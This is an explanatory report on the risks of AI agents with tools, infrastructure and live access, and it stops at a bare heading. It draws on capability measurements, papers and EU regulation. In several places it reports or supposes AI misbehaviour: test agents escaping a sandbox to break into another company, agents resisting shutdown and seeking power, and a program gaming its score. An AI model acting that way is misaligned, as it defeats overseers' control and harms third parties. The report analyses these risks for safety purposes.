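# Do AI systems with tools, infrastructure and live access pose a new class of risk?

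## What changes when a language model is given tools

A large language model is a program, trained on a very large body of writing and computer code, that takes in text and continues it. Most people first used these models as chatbots, where the model answers a question and nothing further happens until the user does something with the answer. AI companies now also sell models connected to other software, so that a model's output can start a program, send an email, pay a bill or change a file on a server. An agent is a language model connected in this way that runs in a loop, choosing an action, seeing the result and choosing again until the task ends.

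Some researchers hold that giving a language model tools creates a kind of risk that did not exist when models only produced text. Others reply that software with access to important systems has been causing damage for decades, and that agents are another case of such software. Judging between these views requires knowing what an agent consists of, which is easiest to see by following one job from start to finish.

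### One repair, done twice

Suppose that customers of a small online shop get an error page when they try to pay if their surname contains an apostrophe. The owner pastes the error message into a chatbot, along with the file she suspects. The chatbot returns a corrected database query and an explanation that the apostrophe probably breaks the original. She copies the new query into the file, tries a payment, gets a different error and pastes that in as well. After four or five rounds, the checkout works. The model has only produced text, and the owner has made every change herself. If one of its suggestions had been a command that deletes every order, no orders would have been deleted unless she ran it.

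Now the owner gives the same job to an agent. Her request goes first to the harness, the software around the model that runs the loop, passes requests on and stores memory. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), describes an agentic language model as a language model plus a harness. The harness combines the owner's request and a description of each available tool into one long text. A tool is a function outside the model that the model can call, and the tools here can read files, run commands and load web pages. The harness sends the text to the model, and the model's reply contains a request, in a fixed format, to read the server's error log. The harness carries out the request, adds the log to the text and sends everything back to the model.

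The model's next reply contains a request for the file named in the log. The reply after that contains a short test that places an order for a Mr O'Brien. The test fails, which confirms the fault. The model then writes an edit and the harness applies it. The O'Brien test now passes, but an older test for discount codes fails. That result also goes into the text, and the model writes a second edit. Once both tests pass, a final call puts the new version on the public site.

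A model with tools still produces only text, but the harness executes that text, often within seconds and with nobody reading it first. The loop also lets the model respond to its own failures. In the chat, the model does nothing more after a wrong answer until the owner comes back with a complaint, whereas an agent can use the result of a failed test in its next attempt. This makes agents useful for long jobs, and they can apply the same process to any obstacle, whether a bug or a refused password. However, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than a hundred experts, found that leading systems still struggled to recover from basic errors in longer workflows.

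A cautious owner would have put the agent in a sandbox instead of the real shop. A sandbox is a closed computing environment meant to keep an agent's actions from reaching systems that people rely on. Here it would be a copy of the shop with invented customers, and if the agent deleted every order there, she would lose only a few minutes. This protection works only if the agent can't get out. In July 2026, by OpenAI's own account, agents it was testing got out of such an environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

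### Tools, infrastructure and live access

Discussions of agents often use "access" for three separate things. Tools are what the model can call. Infrastructure consists of the lasting resources it can use: computing power, storage, credentials such as passwords and keys, the package servers from which programs download components, and other agents. Live access is the ability to affect systems that real people and organisations use. The shop's agent has all three, but each can exist without the others.

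A model whose only tool is a calculator gets better at arithmetic, but it keeps nothing after the calculation ends and doesn't affect anyone's system.

An example of infrastructure alone is a chat service whose harness saves notes from every conversation and inserts them into the next one. The model cannot call functions or reach outside systems, but because the notes persist between sessions, an error or planted instruction in March can affect an answer in June.

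A model can have live access without either of these. A retailer might feed customers' complaints to a model and send its one-word reply, "refund" or "refuse", straight to the payment system. This model calls no tools and stores nothing, and it isn't an agent because it never receives the result of its reply. Its replies still cause real customers to gain or lose money.

The distinction between tools, infrastructure and live access matters because a safeguard against one does little about the others. The shop owner can take away the tool that runs commands, which limits the kinds of action the agent can take. She can wipe the server after each job, so that no stored password or half-finished script survives. Or she can leave the tools and storage in place and cut the connection to the real shop. An agent's action space is the set of all actions that its tools and permissions allow. A long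 list of tools does not by itself make that space dangerous, because a hundred tools inside a well-isolated sandbox can do less to the outside world than one tool that has the password to a company's customer database.

The boundaries are less clear in practice than in these examples. A package server is infrastructure, but if other people download from it, an agent that can write to it also has live access to their machines. A credential stored in a file gives an agent no extra access until the agent finds a tool that accepts it.

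### Words for risk

Five terms help distinguish the later arguments. Hazard, exposure and vulnerability come from the study of natural disasters, and capability and propensity from the testing of AI models. A hazard is a source of possible harm, such as an agent that might run a destructive command on a database. Exposure is what the hazard could affect, in this case the shop's orders and the customers who placed them. Vulnerability is how badly they would be harmed, which depends largely on whether the shop's owner keeps a backup. Capability is what a model can do, and propensity is how often it does something it is able to do.

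These five factors can change independently. A sandbox reduces exposure without changing the model's capability or propensity, and a backup reduces only vulnerability. A newer model may be more capable than the old one but have a lower propensity to run commands that nobody asked for, so the total risk could rise or fall. Testing only one factor therefore cannot show how large the risk is.

### From 2022 to 2026

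Researchers built the first widely copied tool-using language models in 2022 and 2023. In ReAct, published by Yao and colleagues in October 2022, a model alternated written reasoning with actions such as looking up a Wikipedia page. In February 2023, Schick and colleagues at Meta published Toolformer, a model trained to insert calls to a calculator, a search engine and other simple tools into its own text. OpenAI let ChatGPT call outside services through plugins that March. Developers still had to write a connector for each pairing of an AI product with a service, so ten products and a hundred services could require a thousand connectors. In November 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a common standard under which each product and each service needs only one connector, or 110 in all. Models also began to work unattended for longer. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp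 of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the building of its successors), recalls that Anthropic's model Claude could not look things up on the internet in late 2023. By late 2025 Anthropic claimed that Claude could work alone for more than 30 hours on building a workplace chat application. At OpenAI, the work agents did each day rose from half an eight-hour "agent workday" per researcher to 5.7, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian trade-press article on the company's figures. The total can exceed one workday because agents run in parallel. By mid-October 2026 over two thirds of the researchers had at least four running at once.

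### How long a task an agent can finish

How long an agent runs is a poor guide to its ability, because it can run all night and still fail. The most widely cited measure of what agents can do comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that tests AI models. METR rates agents by the difficulty of the tasks they complete, measured by how long a skilled person needs to do them.

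METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt a set of self-contained tasks that a program can mark automatically. The geometric mean of the successful attempts becomes the task's human duration. METR then chooses a harness for the model on a small practice set and gives the resulting agent six independent runs at each task of a larger set. To the results it fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the human duration. With *t* for the duration of a task, the curve can be written as

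P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the fraction is one half, and so *h* is the 50% time horizon: the length of task at which the agent should succeed half the time. METR also reports an 80% horizon, which is always shorter. If *b* were 1, it would be a quarter of *h*.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. Agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster, so the horizon is not the length of time an agent can run alone. An agent's chance of success also varies between two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. METR looked at tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours for GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The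 horizon measures only capability, not propensity or what an agent would do with live access.

The measurements have risen steeply. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 (the model behind the original ChatGPT), 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, and David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy". METR (2026) had enlarged its task set in January, but Opus 4.6 still solved some of the hardest tasks, which left little evidence for setting an upper limit. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that task set.

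METR's newest results came out on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The one-week figure is best treated as rough. METR's earlier task set stopped being reliable at 16 hours, less than half a working week, so the figure has to rest on the longer tasks METR has since added. METR also added work that calls for judgment, on which the models did much worse. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon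 Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review.

Outside statisticians have checked the method and found the trend more reliable than the individual values. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, allowed for uncertainty in the human times, which METR treats as exactly known. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a systematic error as large as the spread between individual testers would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found a problem with the scale. Tasks hardly get harder for AI systems as human time rises from 2 to 30 minutes, but they do get harder beyond that range. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising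 it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

A larger dispute concerns how far any of this carries over to ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that METR's chart greatly overstates what agents can do on real research tasks. OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration* (2026) that in October its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour ones. On that evidence, the task length at which agents succeed half the time is a few hours at most. Success rates also varied widely with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

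METR's methods explain part of the gap. METR times people who are new to a task, so a job that takes one of its testers a day may take an employee who knows the code much less time. It also describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than real work, and has found that scores drop substantially when people judge the whole result instead of letting a program check it. Naam therefore has good reason to object to reading the horizon as the length of job that an agent can take over in a company. His further claim, that real-world ability is also growing much more slowly, is harder to establish from these data. According to iXBT, OpenAI cautions that its staff may have changed which tasks they give to agents as the models improved. If they moved on to harder ones, the success rates understate the progress. Even on these figures, the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents completed alone doubled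 between March and October, from 23% to 46%.

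## The argument for a new category of risk

Time horizons measure how much an agent can do. The argument that agents create a new category of risk starts elsewhere, from the fact that nobody has to act on an agent's output before it takes effect. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. A model that only writes text can cause harm only if a person acts on what it writes.
2. Tools remove that person, because the harness executes the model's output.
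3. A capable model that receives a goal chooses its own means, including means that nobody foresaw.
4. Some of those means are harmful, and the agent's permissions allow them.
5. An agent can therefore cause harm that no person intended or carried out.
6. No existing category of risk covers such harm, so it belongs in a new one.

The claims about text, tools, means and permissions are mostly factual, so evidence can support or weaken them, but the final claim is conceptual because it depends on how people classify risks.

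Text can do harm without anybody acting on it. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) warn in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that humanlike conversation can lead to dependence, emotional entanglement and self-harm, a risk they see in the simplest chat systems as well as in agents. The retailer's refund model is another exception, because its one-word replies moved money even though it had no tools. The premise still holds in a narrower form: apart from its effect on the reader, text changes nothing until a person or a program acts on it.

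Whether tools remove the person between an output and its effect depends on the settings. The shop owner could set the harness to require her approval before every command. Even if she doesn't, she chose the agent, gave it the job and supplied the password, so the tools remove only her decision about each action.

The shop's agent chose its own means when it wrote a harmless test order, for a Mr O'Brien, that the owner had never requested. How often agents choose harmful means depends on their propensity to do so. An agent that picks a destructive command also needs permission to run it, and the damage then depends on the exposure and vulnerability of whatever it reaches.

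If these premises hold, harm that nobody intended or carried out is possible, a modest conclusion that a single case would prove. The weakest step in the argument is from there to a new category of risk, because a bursting dam or a program with a misplaced decimal point can also cause such harm. Engineers call these events accidents, and sceptics such as the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor see AI as a normal technology. Advocates of a new category therefore have to explain how an agent differs from a faulty program. The best candidate is that the agent selects the harmful act because it serves a goal and can try another way if the first one fails, while the faulty program repeats the same error until somebody fixes it.

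### Four meanings of "new"

People who call the risk "categorically new" may be making any of four claims, and evidence for one of them does not establish the others.

| What is said to be new | Evidence for the claim | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The kind of harm | Agents cause a type of damage that earlier software, criminals and careless staff could not cause | The damage in every known case is of a familiar type, such as lost data, stolen money or a service that stops working |
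| The causal route | Logs show that an agent chose a harmful step that no person ordered, approved or foresaw | The logs lead back to a person's instruction, an attacker's message or a line of code that produces the same step every time |
| The size or speed of the harm | With the same job and permissions, agents do far more damage than scripts or employees, or do it far faster | Losses and speeds stay within the range for scripts and employees |
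| The fit with safeguards and laws | Harm occurs although the people in charge applied the standard protections, or the law leaves nobody answerable for it | Standard protections would have prevented the harm but nobody applied them, and existing law assigns responsibility |

A new kind of harm is the hardest of these to establish. Losing an order harms a customer in the same way whether an agent, a script or an angry employee deleted it. The main candidate for a new harm is a permanent loss of human control over AI systems, which no earlier technology has caused. It has not happened with AI either, so the claim rests on arguments about future systems.

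An agent's causal route to harm is easier to check, as long as somebody kept the logs. Whether that route is new depends on what it is compared with. It could be new for software, since ordinary programs don't invent their own methods, but organisations have always given goals to employees who then chose bad ways of reaching them. For example, a salesman with a quota may lie to customers even though his manager never told him to.

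Testing claims about size and speed requires measuring how much agents are used. If the number of agents and the number of incidents both rise tenfold, that shows only that agents are as dangerous as before. Researchers also have to define "far more" beforehand, for instance as ten times the loss per thousand jobs, or they can read any result as confirmation.

The main difficulty in judging safeguards is telling those that don't work from those that nobody used. If the agent deletes every order and the owner has no backup, we learn little about whether backups work against agents. If she instead required approval for each command, received 400 requests a day and soon approved them all without reading, a standard protection would have failed because of the agent's pace. That would be evidence that the protection suits agents poorly, though the evidence might be weaker if a better approval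 system could ask only about risky commands.

### Which property makes an agent dangerous

Advocates of the argument differ over what it is about agents that creates the danger. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, avoid a yes-or-no definition and name four features that increase a system's agency, particularly in combination:

- Underspecification is the degree to which the system can reach a goal without instructions on how to do so.
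- Directness of impact is the degree to which its actions affect the world with no human in between.
- Goal-directedness is the degree to which it behaves as if designed to achieve some measurable objective.
- Long-term planning is the degree to which it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predictions over a long period.

Their example is a literature review. With a search engine, the user types queries, opens papers, follows up references and writes the notes. A more agentic system takes the topic and does these steps itself, so the user no longer decides which papers matter.

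Tools and live access mainly increase directness of impact. Chan and colleagues hold that this alone does not amount to agency, and they give factory robots as a counterexample. Many such robots act on real objects for long periods without an operator, but they stay within the factory and do only what their makers intended. They satisfy the premise about removing the person and are not generally considered a new kind of danger, so it is hard to argue that access by itself creates a new category of risk.

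Chan and colleagues also compare agents with the automated decision systems that courts, hospitals and welfare offices use. In their view, agents differ because they receive tasks without detailed instructions and can act over long periods in open-ended surroundings. Many of the expected harms are the same for both. Some are delayed and spread across society, such as the rise in American rents to which a single rent-setting algorithm may have contributed. Others concern power. People in general could lose it as they hand more decisions to such systems, or the few who build the systems could gain it. A third group comes from behaviour that designers did not expect. A program trained to maximise its score in the boat-racing game *CoastRunners* left the course and circled endlessly, because that earned more points than finishing the race.

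Most of this supports the claim that agents cause harm in a new way better than the claim that they cause a new kind of harm. The gradual loss of collective power comes closest to a new kind, although people can also lose power to bureaucracies and companies. The paper was written to anticipate harms in early 2023, when few agents were in public use, so it could not report how often agents cause them. Chan and colleagues also insist that agency in a machine doesn't reduce anyone's responsibility. They compare developers and operators to employers, whom courts can hold liable for negligent hiring when an employee does damage. On that view, somebody is answerable for a harm even if nobody carried it out, which weakens the claim that existing law cannot deal with agents.

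For Mitchell and colleagues, who work at Hugging Face, the important property is control. They sort systems into five levels according to how much the model decides:

| Level | What the model decides |
|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs; the program only displays its output |
| Router | Which of several prepared paths the program takes |
| Tool call | Which tool to use and what input to give it |
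| Multi-step agent | Which step comes next and whether to continue |
| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run |

"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" (Mitchell et al., 2025) concludes that risk to people rises with a system's autonomy and that nobody should build fully autonomous agents. The paper draws a list of 14 values, such as privacy, accuracy and safety, from product descriptions, industry surveys, case studies and news reports, and considers how each fares as people give the system more control. Its conclusion comes from reasoning about different levels of autonomy, and the paper does not measure rates of harm.

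Their most useful point for the new-category argument is that steps that look safe one at a time can combine into something harmful. Reading a customer file and sending an email may each be fine, but an agent that does both can leak the file. A safeguard that checks each action separately could approve both. They also see a break at the highest level, where an agent writes its own code and can open security holes that the developers did not foresee. Below that level, developers control the code that an agent can use and can, for example, block contact with outside parties.

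However, the levels are a poor guide to what a system can affect. The retailer's refund model is only a router, the second-lowest level, yet it pays out money. An agent that writes and runs code is at the top level even in a sealed sandbox. Mitchell and colleagues partly avoid this problem elsewhere by defining full autonomy as writing and executing code "beyond predefined constraints", which would exclude the sandboxed agent. The two definitions lead to very different bans. If writing and running code is enough, the ban covers the agent that repaired the shop's checkout and every ordinary coding agent. If the agent must also be free of constraints, the ban covers far fewer systems, and its effectiveness depends on how well the constraints hold.

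They end with the example of a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles. Bomber crews ran to their stations before people compared several warning systems and found the error. This is a good reason to keep people in charge of grave decisions. It is weaker evidence that agents pose a new kind of risk, since those computers came close to causing a disaster without any agency.

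*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest claim, about future systems more capable than people. It describes three pillars of agency. Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it. Goal-directedness is a preference for some outcomes over others. Affordances are the actions open to a system, roughly what this report calls its action space. A person with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but paralysed, has no affordances in this sense and so cannot affect the world, however intelligent they are.

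The danger arises when a system has all three. Developers cannot yet specify goals precisely, and a system may learn a different goal from the intended one while behaving well in every test. A system can reach almost any goal more easily if it stays switched on and gains resources, so a capable agent would have reason to resist shutdown and acquire power. With enough ways to act on the world, it might succeed, and people might never regain control, which would be a new kind of harm. Bengio and colleagues accept that nobody knows how likely this is. They rest their case on the precautionary principle, which holds that people should avoid an experiment with a possibly catastrophic outcome of unknown probability until they understand it better.

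Tools and live access supply only one of the three pillars the danger needs, and Bengio and colleagues argue that removing any one of them would prevent most of the ways in which people could lose control. Access is difficult to eliminate, however, which weakens the apparent case for simply restricting it. Even an AI in a sandbox can influence the people who read its answers, and internet access allows far more. They reject the idea that an agent confined to the internet is severely restricted, pointing to what human hackers achieve and noting that the head of an organisation could now do the whole job remotely.

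They would rather remove the goals. Their proposed "Scientist AI" has one component that generates explanations of the available data and another that uses those explanations to estimate the probability that an answer is true. It would have no lasting goals and would not choose actions. It could also act as a check on agents. Before an agent took an action *a*, the Scientist AI would estimate the chance of harm, and the system would allow the action only if

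P(harm | *a*, circumstances) < *t*

where *t* is the highest risk that people are willing to accept. Such a check depends on the quality of the estimate, and the long-term design remains a research plan. Bengio and colleagues also concede that a user could turn the Scientist AI into an agent. An outside program would ask it what an agent pursuing some goal would do next, carry out the answer, report the result and ask again. This is the same loop that the harness ran in the shop.

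### Could AI have stayed a tool?

The idea of a powerful AI that only answers questions is older than language models. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a critique of the Singularity Institute, an organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. One of his objections, reposted as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was that the institute seemed to neglect the difference between a tool and an agent. ("Tool" here means an AI system that leaves every action to people, not a function that a model can call.) His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the best one, which the driver is free to ignore.

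*Tools versus agents*, a contemporary forum post, quotes Karnofsky's definitions of the two kinds of system. Both first calculate which action would most increase some quantity. A tool then explains that action to the user, while an agent performs it. The post gives the example of an AI that is asked to prevent human suffering and finds two plans, one to kill everybody and one to cure all diseases. A tool would display both plans, and a person could reject the one that kills everybody. Karnofsky thought programmers could separate calculating from acting in almost all modern software, and that people should expect advanced AI to take the form of a tool.

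Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, replied that this arrangement would not last, for two reasons. One is economic. A person who approves each action takes time, and the faster the machine becomes, the larger that person's share of the delay. Gwern cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much a process gains when only part of it gets faster. If *h* is the share of the original time that the person takes and the machine's part becomes *s* times faster, the whole process speeds up by

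1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*)

which can never exceed 1/*h*. A person who accounts for half the delay in a trading system therefore limits it to twice its present speed, however fast the computer gets. Competitors who remove the person have no such limit.

The other reason is that acting makes a system better at answering. A system that can choose which data to collect, when to search the internet and how long to work on a problem should learn more than one that only receives data. Gwern gives a short proof that an agent cannot be worse than a tool that only answers questions. The agent can always choose just to answer, so it can match any such tool and sometimes beat it. The proof assumes that the agent has learned when acting helps, which takes data and involves making mistakes.

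Human approval also protects people less than it appears to. Gwern notes that a summary might leave out a plan's main drawback, and that users check less as their trust grows. Even Google Maps affects the world through the drivers who follow it, and can make traffic worse although no driver wants that. *Tools want to become agents*, another forum post, adds that if someone asks a tool for the most effective plan, the answer may be to let the AI act as an agent. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued against the usual picture of advanced AI as a single mind pursuing a goal, and proposed thinking of it as a collection of services.

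Events since 2022 support Gwern's economic argument, as companies added web access, code execution and connectors to their chat products soon after releasing them. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page supporting the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, likewise says that AI companies are trying to build agents because their customers want them. It also claims that training an AI to be more effective tends to make it more driven, but this is a claim about propensity, and sales can't show whether it is true.

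Karnofsky was nonetheless right about the engineering. The model in the shop's agent could be the same one that answered the owner in the chat, and she can still set the harness to display each command instead of running it. He was wrong to expect that people would usually leave it on that setting. But that setting is the most obvious safeguard, and it is still available, which matters for the claim that agents have no precedent among older safeguards. Using it limits the agent's speed, as Amdahl's law implies.

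### Rules about compute and rules about access

Different meanings of "new" lead to different laws. If the danger is a new kind of harm from extremely capable systems, there is a case for controlling which models companies may build. Training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model, is a convenient measure because the developer knows it before release. Regulators can also test capability directly, though the result depends on the harness testers choose.

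If the risk is new because of how AI causes harm, neither measure is enough for a regulator to judge it. A model's training compute is the same whether it answers trivia questions or holds the password to a bank account, and a small model with that password could do more damage than a large one without it. A rule about access would cover the password. Such rules are harder to enforce, because an agent's access changes whenever somebody adds a connector or a credential, often long after the developer has released the model. They also apply to thousands of businesses like the shop instead of a few AI companies.

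The two approaches can be combined. Chan and colleagues suggest limiting computing power to slow the growth of agency, and also banning the use of systems above a certain level of agency in fields such as energy, finance or health care. The ban would require a way to measure agency, which they say researchers still have to develop.

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most powerful models, which it calls "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Both training compute and access to tools can count towards this classification. Under Article 51, in the text at ai-act-law.eu, the law presumes that a model has the necessary capabilities if training it took more than 10^25 calculations. The European Commission can also decide to place a model in this class, using criteria in Annex XIII. *Recital 111*, an explanatory passage in the Commission's online edition,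 lists several of these criteria, including the model's autonomy, its scalability and "the tools it has access to". The Commission has confirmed in published guidance that autonomy or tool use can be decisive.

Under the EU AI Act, access can bring a model into the strictest class even if its training compute is below the threshold. The European Commission does not, however, treat agents as a separate legal category. Its preliminary view is that the Act's existing definitions of AI models and AI systems cover them. That counts against the claim that the definitions in existing law don't fit agents, but it doesn't show whether the Act's duties prevent harm.

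Part of the difficulty is that tools belong to the harness, while the duties for this class fall on the model's developer. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which developers can follow to help demonstrate compliance, addresses this in its safety and security chapter. The chapter applies to models, not complete AI systems, but developers who sign it recognise that they should consider the surrounding software and the computing power available to the model in use, as far as they can reasonably foresee them. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers must examine a model's propensities and affordances, as well as its capabilities, as sources of risk. Loss of control is one of four risks they must always assess.

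The developer thus has to predict what other people will connect to its model. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires companies to review their risk procedures at least once a year after release, taking into account how they expect people to use their models over the next 12 months. Between full assessments, companies run lighter evaluations at points that they choose and must justify. The Code suggests several triggers, including elapsed time, training compute and new affordances. These are only examples, so a company that could justify the choice might rely on time and compute alone, in which case a new tool would not by itself prompt a lighter evaluation.

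## How tools and permissions turn outputs into effects

A new connector can change a model's effects on the world without changing the model. Suppose the shop owner also asks her agent to remove duplicate orders from customers who clicked "pay" twice. The model reads the order list and writes a command that would delete 212 orders. The command is only text, and no order is deleted until the harness passes it on, a credential gives it access to the database, and the database runs it. In a shop without an agent, a person would be involved in each of these steps.

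### From a line of text to a missing order

The model's reply is a tool call, here a request to run a database command. The harness checks that the call has the right format and that the harness's settings allow the tool. An employee told to delete duplicate orders would probably have looked at a few first, and might have noticed that two sisters at one address had bought the same coat in different sizes. The harness's checks can't catch this kind of mistake, because a sensible deletion and a disastrous one have the same format. The model can check its own work, but if it has misunderstood what counts as a duplicate, it is likely to repeat the mistake.

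The command then reaches the database under a credential, in this case the owner's. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (2026) summarises guidance by specialists from the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, and AWS, Amazon's cloud business. It describes agents that log in on a user's behalf and complete multi-step jobs without pausing for approval. An employee would have logged in under her own name, knowing she could be fired or taken to court for what she did. When the agent logs in, the database records the owner's account whether the command came from the owner, a mistake by the agent or a stranger who tricked it.

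Nobody can sue or dismiss an agent, so responsibility falls on the people and companies around it. Constantin (2026), in *Deliverance AI says banks stay accountable when their AI agents fail*, reports this view from Mick McNeil, who heads Deliverance AI. It fits Chan and colleagues' comparison of operators with employers. But liability after the event is only a partial safeguard. An employee who fears the consequences takes more care beforehand, whereas with an agent, whoever sets its permissions has to take that care.

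When a database receives a command to delete orders, it checks only whether the account has permission to delete them. A person who receives a request can also judge whether it makes sense, and refuse if it doesn't. A bank clerk may decline a transfer that looks like fraud, and a supplier may call back about a strange order. Software can replace some of this judgment with fixed limits, such as a maximum payment, but only for problems that somebody anticipated.

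Once the database accepts the command, it deletes the orders in a fraction of a second. Deleting them by hand might have taken an hour, long enough for a colleague to ask what was going on. The SANS and AWS guidance proposes a measure called "attack surface minutes", which is how long a weakness remains exploitable before controls contain it. Agents act in milliseconds, so a response that takes minutes often comes too late to prevent the damage.

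The deletion matters less if the owner can undo it. Last night's backup would restore most of the orders, if the agent could not delete the backup too. The guidance therefore recommends keeping backups in storage that the agent cannot access with its credentials. A backup cannot undo other effects, such as an email that a customer has already read.

Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, try to turn these differences into a score. They grade an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including what it may do (from read-only access to full transactions), how many systems it reaches and whether people can reverse its actions. A single 3 places the agent in the highest risk tier, so low scores elsewhere cannot offset a serious danger. The rule is cautious, but it puts a read-only assistant with long-term memory in the same tier as one that makes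 irreversible payments.

### Tools that read, reason and act

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, is the largest survey of what agents' tools let them do. It divides tools into those that read data (which Stein calls "perception"), those that analyse it and those that change something outside the model. It also separates narrow tools, which work in one constrained setting, from general-purpose tools, which give access to a whole environment such as the web.

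| | Reading | Reasoning | Acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Search for tickets on Ticketmaster | Work through biomedical research questions | Send cryptocurrency through Coinbase |
| General-purpose | Search the internet | Check any website for accessibility | Operate a computer with mouse clicks |

General-purpose action tools enlarge an agent's action space the most, since an agent that controls a mouse can do nearly anything its user's logins permit. They also make it harder to restrict an agent by removing tools. Without its dedicated Google Drive tool, for example, ChatGPT could still reach a user's Drive through a browser with the user's password, or by running code that holds an access token.

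Stein collected 177,436 tools that developers had published between November 2024 and February 2026. All came from public servers for the Model Context Protocol, the common standard for connectors. Each server is a small program that offers one or more tools to agents. Searches of the code-sharing site GitHub and a registry called Smithery produced 73,338 candidate servers. Stein removed duplicates, servers that no GitHub user had starred and entries that were not working servers with clearly described tools, which left 19,388. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model, then labelled each tool. As a proxy for use, Stein took monthly downloads from two large package registries, which had figures for 3,854 of the servers.

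Most published tools only read or analyse data, and 36% are action tools. But action tools' share of downloads rose from 27% to 65% over the 16 months, and from 21% to 71% among servers from registered companies. Much of the growth came from general-purpose tools that operate a browser or a whole computer, so agents are gaining the ability to act mainly in the settings that are hardest to control.

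Software and IT work accounts for 90% of server downloads. Most action tools support medium-stakes occupations such as systems administration. The medical tools process images but do not authorise prescriptions. The exception is finance, where Stein counted 47 servers able to make payments in January 2025 and 1,578 in February 2026.

The 65% is a share of tool downloads, not of agents' actions. Once a tool is installed, an agent may call it a thousand times or never. Stein also counts each installation of a server as one download of every tool on it. If a server has one tool for reading files and four for changing them, a developer who installs it only to read files adds four action downloads and one reading download. The figures omit remotely hosted servers and the ready-made connectors in chat products, and may mostly reflect what developers are trying out.

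The labels contain errors as well. Human reviewers agreed with the model on 81% of the labels for reading, reasoning and acting, and on 72% of those for narrow and general-purpose. Random mistakes are unlikely to have produced the rise of 38 percentage points, but the counting rule could explain part of it if the servers that became popular later bundle more action tools. The study is good evidence that developers increasingly install tools that can act, but it does not measure how often those tools do harm.

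### Small risks over many steps

An agent that acts more often has more chances to do damage. If each step has a probability *p* of a harmful side effect, and the steps are independent, the probability of at least one such effect in *n* steps is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If *p* is 0.1%, a figure chosen for illustration, a ten-step job has about a 1% chance of a harmful side effect, and a 500-step job has a chance of 1 − 0.999^500, or about 39%. To get the 500-step figure below 1%, the developer would have to reduce the risk per step to about 1 in 50,000. An agent that seems very safe on short jobs can therefore still be unsafe to leave running overnight.

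Stein cites a survey in which 68% of organisations deploying agents restricted them, typically to ten steps or fewer before a person intervened. An agent that takes 500 steps in fifty batches still has a 39% chance of causing a side effect somewhere. Reviews between batches help because a person can catch a mistake before the agent builds hundreds of further steps on it.

The formula fails when one cause affects many steps. Suppose that in one run out of a hundred the agent mistakes the live shop for the test copy. Every step of that run has a 10% chance of doing harm, and all the other runs are harmless. The average risk is still 0.1% per step, but now only about 1% of runs do any harm, and a bad run causes about fifty harmful side effects. The owner can't tell from the average per step whether to expect frequent small accidents or a rare disaster.

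Mistakes can also lead to more mistakes. An agent that deletes a file in error may write a faulty replacement, which breaks the next step. The risk then grows during the run, so an estimate from short tests will be too low for long runs. Noticing the error and restoring the file has the opposite effect. The risk also depends on the mix of tools. If only 50 of the 500 steps change anything, and only those carry the 0.1% risk, the chance of a harmful side effect falls to about 5%.

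### The lethal trifecta

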